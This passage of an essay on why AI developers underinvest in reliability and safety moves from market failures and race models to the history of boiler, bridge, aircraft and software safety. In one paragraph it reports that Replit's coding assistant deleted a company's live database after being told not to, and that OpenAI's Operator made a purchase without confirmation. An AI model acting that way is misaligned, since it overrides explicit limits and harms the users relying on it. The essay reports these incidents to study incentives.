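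Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think AI buyers are in much this position. Airline passengers can't assess the software that flies the plane, and most customers will be no better at assessing a neural network. Buyers could wait and see how often a system fails, but then they and other people suffer the failures. Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, add that developers may not know how safe their systems are either. This differs from Akerlof's problem, in which sellers know what they are selling. A vendor who doesn't know its agent's failure rate may honestly overstate its reliability, and takes a risk by offering a guarantee.

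A shop can solve part of the problem by running its own tests. If an agent handles 300 past requests without a mistake, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar requests is below 1%. To be equally confident that fewer than one request in 10,000 will empty the account, the shop would need about 30,000 requests without such a failure. Buyers can therefore learn about ordinary mistakes by testing, but almost no one can run enough tests to learn about rare disasters.

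There is decent evidence that buyers of AI are poorly informed. For example, few benchmarks report uncertainty or test complete real-world tasks. The claim that this makes developers neglect reliability is still an inference from the theory. The extreme outcome, in which good products disappear, has clearly not happened, since the newer agents in Princeton's study were generally more reliable than the older ones.

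### Harm to other people

Even a perfectly informed buyer cares mainly about its own losses. The economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard account of this problem in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was a railway whose engines throw sparks into the woods beside the track. If the railway doesn't have to pay for the burnt trees, it will spend too little on preventing sparks.

When a refund agent pays too much, the shop loses money and complains to the vendor. When it wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses money and the shop gains, at least until customers start to leave. A vendor who listens only to shops will therefore sell an agent that rarely overpays but often refuses valid claims. More competition between vendors would not correct this, because they are all competing to please shops.

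Askell and colleagues give the example of courts buying software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, when defendants are the ones who suffer from its errors. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are also spread so thinly that no court could assign them to one company. And a company can't pay more than it has. A firm worth $1 billion stands to lose the same amount from a $1 billion disaster as from a $100 billion one, so it has too little reason to guard against the larger one.

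AI failures are known to harm people who did not choose the system. Rabanser and colleagues list three well-known incidents. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database after being told not to, OpenAI's Operator bought something without asking the user to confirm, and a New York City chatbot gave business owners illegal advice. The first two incidents harmed customers, who can switch to another provider. In New York, the city supplied the chatbot, but the business owners bore the risk. However, we cannot tell from incidents like these how much effort the developers would have made if they had had to pay for the damage.

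### Races to finish first

Caution also puts a team at a disadvantage when speed matters. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

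Each team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works. Here e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

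s = μ/(en),

or at total safety if that number is above 1. With more rivals, a team is less likely to be the winner whose AI goes wrong, but cutting corners helps it just as much. That is why more teams make the race more dangerous.

The formulas give these risks of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
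| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. Two teams that know nothing about capabilities both take full precautions, but a team that learns it is weak takes risks to compensate. If everyone's capability is public and the leading team has a close rival, the leader cuts safety until the rival would gain nothing by trying to overtake it. Lowering enmity (e) to 0.5 reduces the risk for five teams that know nothing about capabilities from 60% to 20%. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because a strong team is then more likely to win without taking risks.

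The result about information depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises steadily, and whenever the more advanced firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race if that risk is low and hold back without government intervention if it is high, while at intermediate levels either outcome can last. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a firm that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts. Openness is therefore dangerous when firms can use it only to decide how much risk to take, but useful when they can use it to enforce mutual restraint. Because real developers constantly revise their plans, the newer model is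 the better guide to the effects of openness.

Both models concern disasters that would stop everyone. The same logic applies to ordinary reliability, such as whether a refund agent makes mistakes, only if being first is worth a lot, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that this often outweighs the advantage of being first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also delay too long so they can learn from a rival's release.

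### Why one company cannot fix it alone

If being first does matter, responsible development is a collective action problem, according to Askell and colleagues. Every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to gain by being a little less careful than the rest. If they all become less careful, they finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, with riskier products. This is different from a price war, which also hurts the companies but helps the public.

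Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate:

- they trust one another;
- they all gain a lot if everyone is careful;
- a careful company loses little if the others cheat;
- a cheat gains little;
- they all lose a lot if nobody is careful.

They stress that companies could agree on a level of safety and still compete on everything else, as drug companies do. Drug companies also hurry to market, but regulators, courts and customers have raised the minimum level of safety they must all meet.

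Paying for more safety research is an alternative to such cooperation, but faster development can cancel the benefit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each model for safety work, so a company could double its safety staff and still put no more researcher-months into each model than before. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint more likely, but it can still be an equilibrium for both firms to race even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

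*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing through a period in which AI increasingly automates its own development. In the model, if they devote 5% of their computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Raising that share to 25% at every laboratory lowers the chance only to 53.6%. If all three instead moved at the speed that is best for them jointly, the chance would fall to 4.1%, and the period would last 69 months instead of 18. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), adds that some safety research also advances capability, so it can bring the danger closer as well as reduce it.

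These percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario. He also set how much finishing earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning, choosing a value that would make racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research. The model therefore assumes that laboratories race hard, so it can't be evidence that they do. It does show that, if laboratories race for a large prize, a safety budget alone leaves them with the same reason to hurry.

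In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), dividing the same total resources among more firms also shifts effort from safety to speed. Past a critical market size, firms in the model race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

Experiments offer some direct evidence on how people behave in races, though not on how companies do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han in which two players each choose Safe, which moves them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves them 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average. The winner may then suffer a setback, which is more likely the more often they chose Unsafe. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in such a race chose Unsafe more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their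 opponent's last move. Their general attitude to risk did not fully explain their choices.

The best evidence about actual companies is their own conduct. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped promising to pause in cases where it has no significant lead. A race model would predict that decision, but a company that wanted to move fast for other reasons could also use its rivals as an excuse.

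### Credit and careers

In the count by Strauss and colleagues, universities gave a smaller share of their papers to safety and reliability than companies did. Commercial races are a poor explanation for this, because universities don't sell AI products. Academics compete for credit, and the sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that most of the credit in science goes to whoever is first. It is much easier to tell who first reached a record score than who first made a system fail less erratically.

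A higher score is also easier to review, which matters because peer review can take months or years, as Koch and Peterson note. A reviewer can see within a minute that one number in a table is larger than another, whereas a paper on reliability first has to justify its definition of reliability. Reliability experiments also need more computing power, since running every task five times takes five times as much. The field's narrowing around benchmarks makes the problem worse, because the reviewers built their own careers on scores.

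This explanation is plausible, and Koch and Peterson's interviews support parts of it, but a comparison of how often conferences accept reliability papers and papers that report record scores would be much better evidence. ICML accepted the Princeton study of reliability in 2026, so reviewers can be persuaded to accept such work.

### Why developers might invest anyway

Customers complain about unreliable AI more than about anything else. In December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and worries. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 26.7% raised unreliability, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. People could raise several concerns, and for many, unreliability was not the main one. But 37% said it gets in the way of good decisions, compared with 22% who were excited about AI's help in making them. Most of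 those who complained had experienced the problem themselves.

That gives developers a strong reason to improve, although the people surveyed were active Anthropic users whose complaints had not yet made them leave. Customers also want some kinds of safety much more than others. More people worried that AI is too restricted (11.7%) than that it might escape control or threaten human existence (6.7%). Market pressure is therefore likely to do more for reliability than for AI safety research, and it may discourage some precautions.

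Reputation gives developers a reason to prevent larger failures. One of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects developers to want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 American nuclear accident, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. But that backlash would hit every developer, so the company at fault would bear only part of it. Anthropic reports that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, so developers also have little trust left to lose. The expert study also includes a proposal for developers to jointly own an insurance company and police each other through it, which would give them a direct stake in one another's failures.

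Courts can make companies pay for harm to others, but Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody was sure who would be liable when an autonomous system injured a member of the public. The law is clearer for simpler cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. Making the airline pay, rather than the chatbot's developer, gives airlines a reason to demand better chatbots. But the award was only several hundred dollars, and most people would not bring a case over that amount.

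The strongest commercial reason to invest in reliability may be that customers want to stop checking the AI's work. Suppose an AI refund agent saves a shop $4 of staff time per request, checking each decision takes $3 of staff time, and an unchecked mistake costs $50. With checking, the shop saves $1 per request, ignoring the cost of correcting mistakes. Without checking, it saves an average of $4 − $50p, where p is the failure rate, so it saves more by not checking only if p is below 6%. At a failure rate of 1%, it saves $3.50 per request without checking.

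A vendor can charge far more for cutting its agent's failure rate from 2% to 1% than for cutting it from 10% to 9%, because at 9% customers will still check every decision. How much companies can earn from reliability depends on what they sell, and CNAS (2026), an American think tank, expects that different business models could produce more or less demand for safety and security. A company that sells unattended agents to banks has to make them reliable enough that the banks stop checking their decisions, while a company that sells a chatbot for drafting emails may never need to reach that level.

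## How did steam boilers, bridges and aircraft become dependable?

Passengers on the Mississippi in the 1830s could see which steamboat was fastest but not which had a cracked boiler. Steamboat owners therefore had much the same incentives as a vendor of refund agents, and their record is long enough to show what those incentives led to. Nancy Leveson (1992) used that record to warn her fellow software engineers in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) later reprinted the paper.

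### The move to high pressure

James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Higher pressure would have given more power for less money, but Watt thought the danger of explosion was unacceptable, and his patent kept competitors out until 1800. Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States then built engines in which high-pressure steam pushed the piston directly. Watt campaigned against them, and Trevithick complained that Watt and his partner were exaggerating an accident in the newspapers. Watt had a commercial interest in low-pressure engines, but he was right that high-pressure steam was dangerous.

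The new engines suited American rivers, where fuel was plentiful and both money and skilled workers were scarce. Owners competed on speed and cost. According to Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008), cheap recruits known as "six-weeks" engineers displaced skilled engineers on the boats. Bored passengers urged captains to race. A journal reported in 1830 that one captain, about to lose a race, jumped on the safety valve and swore he would win or blow up.

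Engineers also had a better reason to override safety valves. A boat that lacked power in a strong current could hit rocks or another vessel, so a valve that limited pressure could itself cause an accident.

The boilers were long iron cylinders, with flues carrying hot gas through the water. On a steamboat, only about an inch of water covered the flues, compared with 14 inches on a locomotive. The engine drove the pump that refilled the boiler, so when a boat stopped at a landing, the pump stopped while the fire kept burning. The water level fell and the exposed iron overheated and weakened, which is why most explosions happened at or near docks. Makers added safety valves and lead plugs that were supposed to melt when a boiler overheated, but explosions continued. Leveson blames poor understanding of what happened inside a boiler and designers' assumption that careful, competent people would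 run it.

### Experiments, a weak law and a stronger one

In 1830 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed between 40 and 60 people. The Treasury then paid for experiments on boilers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, which historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research. Alexander Dallas Bache's team spent five years on the experiments and blew up some boilers in a quarry.

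The researchers disproved two popular theories about why boilers exploded. One held that water split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. The other held that injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam raised the pressure, but the experiments showed that it lowered the pressure. The researchers also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. The Franklin Institute published its first report on the experiments in 1836, but few people on the rivers read the findings. Outside the institute's journal, only 500 copies were printed. The Commissioner of Patents circulated 10,000 copies of long extracts in 1849.

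Congress was slow to act. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) lists opposition from owners, disagreement about the causes, and doubts about whether the Constitution allowed Congress to interfere with private property in this way. Senator Thomas Hart Benton helped defeat one bill, remarking that he had never been in an accident because he always asked whether the machinery was in good order.

On 25 April 1838, the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. The death toll is usually given as about 150, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* estimates that more than 300 people were aboard and 117 survived, which implies over 180 deaths. The U.S. Congress passed the first federal safety law within months. It required inspections by people with no stake in making engines or boilers, but set no standard for those inspections. The inspectors' only pay was a $5 fee from the owner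 for each inspection. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but victims rarely sued because many owners had no money to pay them. The Waterways Journal counts at least 70 explosions and more than 600 deaths between 1841 and 1848. In ten years, the law's manslaughter section led to 18 prosecutions and nine convictions, mostly punished by fines.

The law of August 1852 had more force because the U.S. Congress denied operating papers to any passenger steamboat that failed to comply. Nine supervising inspectors, appointed by the president, oversaw local inspectors who licensed engineers and pilots, as Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* explains. Every year an inspector had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level, so that a weak boiler would leak or crack without an explosion of steam. The law also required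 a locked safety valve and a reliable water supply. In return, the owners got rid of the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

The Treasury also promoted the Evans safety guard, which owed much to Bache's research. The guard used a metal alloy that melted at a set temperature to warn the engineer. By 1855 the Treasury had put it on hundreds of boats, but it apparently worked badly. The engineers called it "humbug" and had got rid of it by the early 1860s, while the older gauges and valves stayed in use.

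### Did the law make steamboats safer?

The standard account, by the historian John Burke in 1966, is that free enterprise failed to control explosions until scientists and public anger persuaded Congress to step in. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, tested it against estimates of how far people travelled on western steamboats. These are averages of their yearly rates:

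| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 44 | 238 |
| 1847–1851 | 9 | 105 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

Explosions per mile had therefore fallen by 80% before the law of 1852. The public hardly noticed, because traffic grew faster than safety improved. The estimates imply about four explosions in 1825 and 16 in 1850, while person-miles increased 32-fold. Deaths per mile fell more slowly than explosions per mile, partly because boats carried more people.

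Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the 1838 law but a large effect from the 1852 law. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate of explosions per mile in 1853 would have been more than four times the actual rate. By 1860, the projected rate was about 1.7 times the actual rate. The 1852 law seems to have quickly produced safety gains that might have taken another decade or so through gradual improvement.

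That estimate is uncertain because better water gauges, and pumps that worked while a boat was stopped, had spread in the years just before 1852 and may explain some of the effect attributed to the law. Langlois and colleagues think the water test was especially important. The law's pressure limit probably mattered less. Historians disagree on whether it was 110 or 150 psi, but Bernhardt reports that inspectors were satisfied if boats stayed below 170.

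Inspection also failed to prevent the worst explosion, which killed well over a thousand people on the steamboat *Sultana* near Memphis in April 1865. The U.S. Coast Guard quotes the man who patched the boat's boiler as saying that the captain had been in too much of a hurry for proper repairs. Congress put the inspectors under a central office in 1871.

### Factory boilers, insurers and the ASME code

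None of these laws covered boilers on land. In Britain, explosions of land boilers killed 77 people in the 1830s and 710 in the 1860s. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* found that deaths after 1840 rose faster than the horsepower in use. Some operators put bricks on safety valves. A factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

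Coroners' juries investigated the fatal explosions, but few jurors or witnesses understood boilers. They usually returned a verdict of accidental death, which the engineer William Fairbairn thought owners took as permission to carry on. In 1869 the Manchester Steam Users' Association and a boiler insurance company asked for compulsory expert witnesses, partly because they hoped to avoid government inspection. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided for official investigation of explosions, but Parliament never set up regular state inspection of factory boilers, so private inspection probably deserves much of the credit for Britain's later safety record. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, according to Leveson. The United States had about twice as many people, which explains very little of the difference.

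In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began in 1866 to insure boilers that it inspected. Because it had to pay when an insured boiler exploded, it had good reason to look for cracks. But it could inspect only its own customers' boilers, and in 1897 it still recorded about one explosion a day across the country.

On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. The likely cause was a crack hidden under a riveted overlap, where an inspector couldn't see it, so better inspection alone would not have been enough. Massachusetts adopted rules for building boilers in 1907, and Ohio followed. Because the rules differed between states, boiler makers had their own reason to want a single standard. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) completed one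 in 1914 and published it the next year, and states gradually wrote it into law.

### Leveson's lesson for software

Leveson likened the steam engine, which improved quickly, to computer hardware, and the boiler, which lagged behind, to software. For computers in dangerous systems, she preferred the example of Elihu Thomson, an electrical inventor who argued that a company with good safety devices could make high-voltage current safe and win customers by doing so. She did not want to keep computers out of these systems, as Watt had tried to prevent the use of high-pressure steam.

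Her main recommendation was to keep critical systems simple until engineers understood them. A Canadian utility had licensed a nuclear shutdown program of about 6,000 lines, short enough for engineers to analyse as well as test. A British equivalent, still under review in 1992, had 100,000 lines and combined the shutdown functions with ordinary control functions.

She also warned against safety measures based on a wrong idea of what causes accidents, such as the lead plugs. Some aircraft makers had several teams write the same program independently and let the computers vote on the answer. Voting works well when hardware fails at random, but voting on software relies on different programmers making different mistakes, and several experiments cast doubt on that assumption. AI agents built on the same model can also make the same mistakes.

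Leveson also argued that reliability and safety are different properties. A system that always does what its designers specified can still cause an accident, and a system that often stops working can be very safe if it always stops in a harmless state.

Her history follows Burke's, but the later figures weaken her claim that trial and error is a very slow way to learn. On the rivers, it cut the explosion rate by four-fifths in a little over 20 years, when few boatmen had read the science, though more than two thousand people died in the process.

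### Two bridges

On 28 December 1879 the central part of the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed in a gale as a train crossed it, killing everyone aboard. The traditional toll is 75, but later researchers could confirm only 59 victims. The North British Railway had built the bridge to win traffic from a rival, and its engineer, Thomas Bouch, was known for building railways cheaply. A government inspector had approved the bridge the year before.

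The court of inquiry learned that Bouch had made no special allowance for wind. It also found poor castings and maintenance, and its chairman held Bouch chiefly to blame. In 1881 a government committee recommended that railway bridges withstand a wind load of 56 pounds per square foot, and engineers designed the Forth Bridge to that figure. The exact cause of the Tay collapse is still disputed. Some engineers think wind alone was enough, while Peter Lewis of the Open University has argued that passing trains had already cracked the iron lugs that held the bracing.

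The Quebec Bridge, which was to have the longest span in the world, collapsed during construction on 29 August 1907 and killed 75 workers. The consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, but the designers did not properly update their estimate of the bridge's own weight. When Cooper learned that the steel was heavier than planned, he accepted the higher stresses. He had also resisted a proposal for the government to have another engineer review his decisions. For weeks before the collapse, men at the site had noticed that some of the steel struts were bending.

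A royal commission reported in 1908 that the struts were badly designed, and blamed errors of judgment by Cooper and the builder's chief designer. The commissioners added that the profession didn't know enough about large steel columns to design such a bridge economically. The Canadian government took over the project and appointed a board of engineers. The replacement bridge had much heavier members and opened in 1917, after a second accident in 1916 had killed 13 more people.

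The collapse also became a lesson in professional duty. It was one of several reasons Canadian provinces began to restrict engineering to licensed practitioners around 1920. Since 1925, engineering graduates have taken an oath and worn an iron ring. Contrary to popular legend, the first rings were not made from the wrecked bridge.

### Aircraft and the billion-hour target

American aviation companies asked for regulation early because they believed people would not fly without it. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the federal government power to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. Certification requires a manufacturer to show the authority that a design meets published requirements before an airline can carry passengers in the aircraft. The authority also checks that the factory builds each aircraft to the approved design.

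Certification did not prevent the Comet disasters. The British company de Havilland beat its American rivals to the first jet airliner, which entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a complete fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until metal fatigue split it open. De Havilland had tested for fatigue too, but on a section it had earlier subjected to much higher pressure, which made the metal more resistant to cracking. The recovered wreckage of the first aircraft showed a failure that began at an opening in the roof, so the popular explanation that square passenger windows caused the crashes is too simple.

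International rules adopted in 1951 state that accident investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The United States created the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 and made it fully independent of the transport department in 1975, so that investigators could criticise the regulator freely.

Airlines also needed to tell each other about near misses, as a crash that killed 92 people in Virginia in December 1974 showed. The airliner's crew had misread an approach instruction and descended too early. Weeks before, another airline's crew had narrowly survived the same mistake, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report such incidents confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

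Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimate that the worldwide risk of death on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and training all contributed, so regulation does not explain the whole improvement.

By the 1980s regulators also had a numerical target for aircraft systems. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours from all causes, with roughly a tenth of them due to system failures. That makes one per ten million hours. If an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could each destroy it, each may occur at most

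(1/10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

times per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, and whether any test could show so low a rate is a separate problem. The target applies to each catastrophic failure separately, and it does not cover a pilot's mistakes.

Dependability also requires engineers to recognise which failures are catastrophic. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model when it developed the 737 MAX, and it gave the aircraft software that could push the nose down on a signal from a single sensor. Boeing had rated a malfunction of that software as less than catastrophic. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

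### The three cases compared

| | Steam boilers | Bridges | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did firms compete on? | Speed, power and low costs | Railway traffic, price and record spans | Speed, operating cost and delivery dates |
| Did competition delay safety? | Yes, although boats sometimes needed the extra power | Probably, through tight budgets, but poor judgment mattered too | At times, but companies also asked for regulation |
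| Who forced the change? | Congress on rivers; insurers, states and engineers on land | Official inquiries, governments and the profession | Companies and Congress, later investigators and regulators |
| How long did it take? | 36 years on rivers (1816–1852); about a century on land | Two years for a wind standard; ten to replace the Quebec Bridge | About 50 years from the first US law to shared incident reports |
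| Did theory come before the rules? | Experiments came before the effective rules, and fuller theory came later | Basic theory came first; knowledge of wind and large columns lagged | Much of it did, but investigators kept finding gaps |

The boiler case fits LeCun's claim that devices come before the theory that explains them. It also fits Rahimi's call for simple experiments, because Bache's team disproved the hydrogen theory long before anyone fully understood how a boiler makes steam. Boilers on land took longest to become safe, and for much of that time no competent person was required to explain why one had burst. Official inquiries had to explain the Tay and Quebec bridge collapses, and in aviation, investigating accidents became a permanent job. Three cases can't prove that investigation made these technologies dependable, especially since a fallen bridge is much harder to ignore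 than a series of explosions in separate factories.

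## How did electronics and software respond to their own failures?

Electronic failures were even easier to overlook than boiler explosions. When a vacuum tube (the glass forerunner of the transistor) burned out in a radio, the failure rarely hurt anyone, and a technician could replace the tube within minutes. The American armed forces began a broad effort to reduce these failures only around 1950, when they realised that maintaining their electronics cost more than designing and building them.

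### Failing tubes

Henney, Lopatin and Zimmer (1956) collected failure figures for the Air Force in *Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment*. During the Second World War, up to 60% of the airborne equipment shipped to the Far East arrived damaged, and the electronics on bombers ran for barely 20 hours without trouble. In 1949, about 70% of the Navy's electronic equipment was reportedly not working properly. The Ad Hoc Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment, an official study group, then found that radio sets had problems 14% of the time, sonar 48% and radar 84%.

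Tubes got most of the blame because technicians replaced about five of them for every component of another kind. That ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because the tube count came from 4,000 pieces of equipment and the other count from 1,850. Per piece of equipment, the ratio was nearer two to one. Researchers at Cornell University also found no defect in about 30% of the rejected tubes they tested. Either technicians were throwing away good tubes or designers had built circuits that couldn't use a tube over its full permitted range, and better tubes would have solved neither problem.

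### Why good parts make a poor system

Suppose that a device stops if any one of its parts fails, and that the parts fail independently. Engineers call this a series system. Its chance of working is the product of the parts' chances:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If a device needs all 1,000 of its parts and each works 99.9% of the time, the device's reliability, R, is 0.999 to the thousandth power, or about 37%. For the device to reach 99%, each part would need to reach about 99.999%.

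Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the total running time divided by the number of failures. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−t/MTBF), the same formula as for an agent with a constant chance of a fatal mistake. The failure rates of parts in series add, so a device with n identical parts in series has one nth of a single part's MTBF. By 1953 the aiming equipment for antiaircraft guns used 500 tubes. If each tube had failed on average once every 10,000 hours, the tubes alone would have stopped the equipment about every 20 hours.

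A device with an MTBF of 20 hours has only a 37% chance of running for 20 hours without a failure, and a 61% chance of running for ten, though MTBF is easy to misread as a period of safe running. Designers can improve those odds with better parts, fewer parts or backups. If either of two parts can do the job alone and each works 99% of the time, both will fail only once in 10,000 tries, provided that nothing makes them fail together.

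### The AGREE report

The Ad Hoc Group recommended that the armed services set numerical reliability requirements, collect better failure data, and test new designs in the laboratory and the field before full production. In August 1952, according to Bennett (1960), the Defense Department formed the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE).

AGREE's 1957 report turned these recommendations into a procedure. Before the military would accept a product, the manufacturer had to run samples under realistic stress and show that they reached a minimum mean time between failures (MTBF). The electronics company RCA (1969) claimed to be the first to apply such a test. The report used the classical definition of reliability, which the Princeton researchers admitted they couldn't yet apply to AI agents. Saleh and Marais (2006) argue in *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history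 of reliability engineering* that the report founded reliability engineering and that the unreliable vacuum tube was the catalyst for the discipline.

*Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* compares the 20 trouble-free hours of wartime bomber electronics with an average of more than 950 hours for later equipment. Transistors had replaced most tubes in the meantime, so reliability engineering accounts for only part of the improvement.

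The armed forces also stopped insisting on reliability. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) cites Defense Department estimates that major systems met their reliability requirements in 41% of operational tests between 1985 and 1990, but in only 20% between 1996 and 2000. A senior defence official blamed reforms of the mid-1990s, which scrapped military standards and cut the staff who oversaw reliability. Other tallies show fewer failures. One found that 30% of 170 systems since 1985 had failed to demonstrate the required reliability. Still, half of the 52 systems that the department's test office evaluated from 2006 to 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, and the department cancelled none of them.

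In the F-22A fighter program, for example, the Defense Department carried most of the financial risk and chose to spend the development money mainly on requirements other than reliability. After seven years of production, the Air Force needed an unplanned $400 million, partly to bring the aircraft up to its basic reliability requirement. Engineers had by then known how to specify and test reliability for half a century, but a contractor had little reason to do it well for a customer who would buy the aircraft anyway.

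### The 1968 software conference

Software needed different remedies because programs don't wear out. A program fails when something triggers a mistake in its design. Every copy contains the same mistake, so a backup computer running the same program will usually fail too.

In October 1968, NATO's science committee brought more than 50 specialists from 11 countries to a conference in Garmisch, Germany. Naur and Randell (1969) edited the conference report, *Software Engineering*. The organisers had chosen the title "software engineering" to provoke, because it implied that programmers lacked the theory and discipline of established engineers.

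The worst example was OS/360, the operating system for IBM's new family of computers. It reportedly cost IBM over $50 million a year and took at least 5,000 person-years of work. One participant, Kinslow, remarked that no engineer would build a bridge of unprecedented span from new materials for a kind of traffic never seen, which was how IBM had built OS/360. Another, Graham, said that programmers worked as the Wright brothers had, building the whole thing, pushing it off a cliff, letting it crash and starting again.

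Edward David of Bell Labs and Alexander Fraser of Cambridge thought the root cause of the "software gap" between what people attempted and what they achieved was that companies squeezed research, development and production into one project. David also mentioned "the competitive rush to make available the latest techniques". John Buxton added that salesmen disguised research as an ordinary production job. Robert McClure partly blamed the industry's refusal to re-engineer last year's model. He pointed out that customers had been content for years with a limited system on one IBM machine, while a rival's customers complained loudly about a substantially better system because the rival had promised far more.

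Most of the proposals were modest. Ascher Opler suggested that manufacturers either announce nothing until a system worked well, or announce it early, say which parts were uncertain, and promise delivery in four or five years. Alan Perlis and Kinslow wanted new systems to evolve from old ones. Douglas McIlroy proposed a market in standard software components, like the parts hardware engineers buy from catalogues. Stanley Gill advised everyone not to demand much more of software than the technology could deliver unless they could tolerate the risk.

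The participants disagreed about how bad things were. Hastings, who worked with large OS/360 installations, said their users were getting what they needed more cheaply than ever. Buxton reckoned that 99% of computers worked tolerably well. Kenneth Kolence disliked the word "crisis" because, he said, nobody had trouble with payroll programs. Douglas Ross replied that healthy arms and legs don't help someone who is having a heart attack. Brian Randell asked whether any existing system was good enough for people's lives to depend on it from one second to the next.

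Historians have since questioned the story told about the meeting. Haigh (2010), in *Crisis, What Crisis?*, found the phrase "software crisis" only once in the 1968 report, in text written by the editors. He thinks it spread mainly because Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, used it in a prize lecture in 1972. Dijkstra wanted mathematically trained programmers to replace most of the existing ones, so a crisis suited his argument. Nearly everyone at Garmisch was a researcher, and most worked on operating systems and compilers (programs that translate other programs into machine instructions). The managers who ran business computing weren't there. Hellige (2006) goes further and calls the crisis "greatly exaggerated". The report is good evidence that big operating systems were in trouble, but it shows little about the programs most companies used.

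### Shaw's route from craft to engineering

Two years before Leveson likened software to the steam boiler, Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University looked at older fields to see how they had become engineering. Shaw (1990), in *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software*, described a path with three stages. A National Academies report printed an early version of her scheme:

| | Craft | Commercial production | Professional engineering |
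|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Virtuosos and amateurs | Skilled craftsmen | Educated professionals |
| How they work | Intuition and brute force | Established procedure | Analysis and theory |
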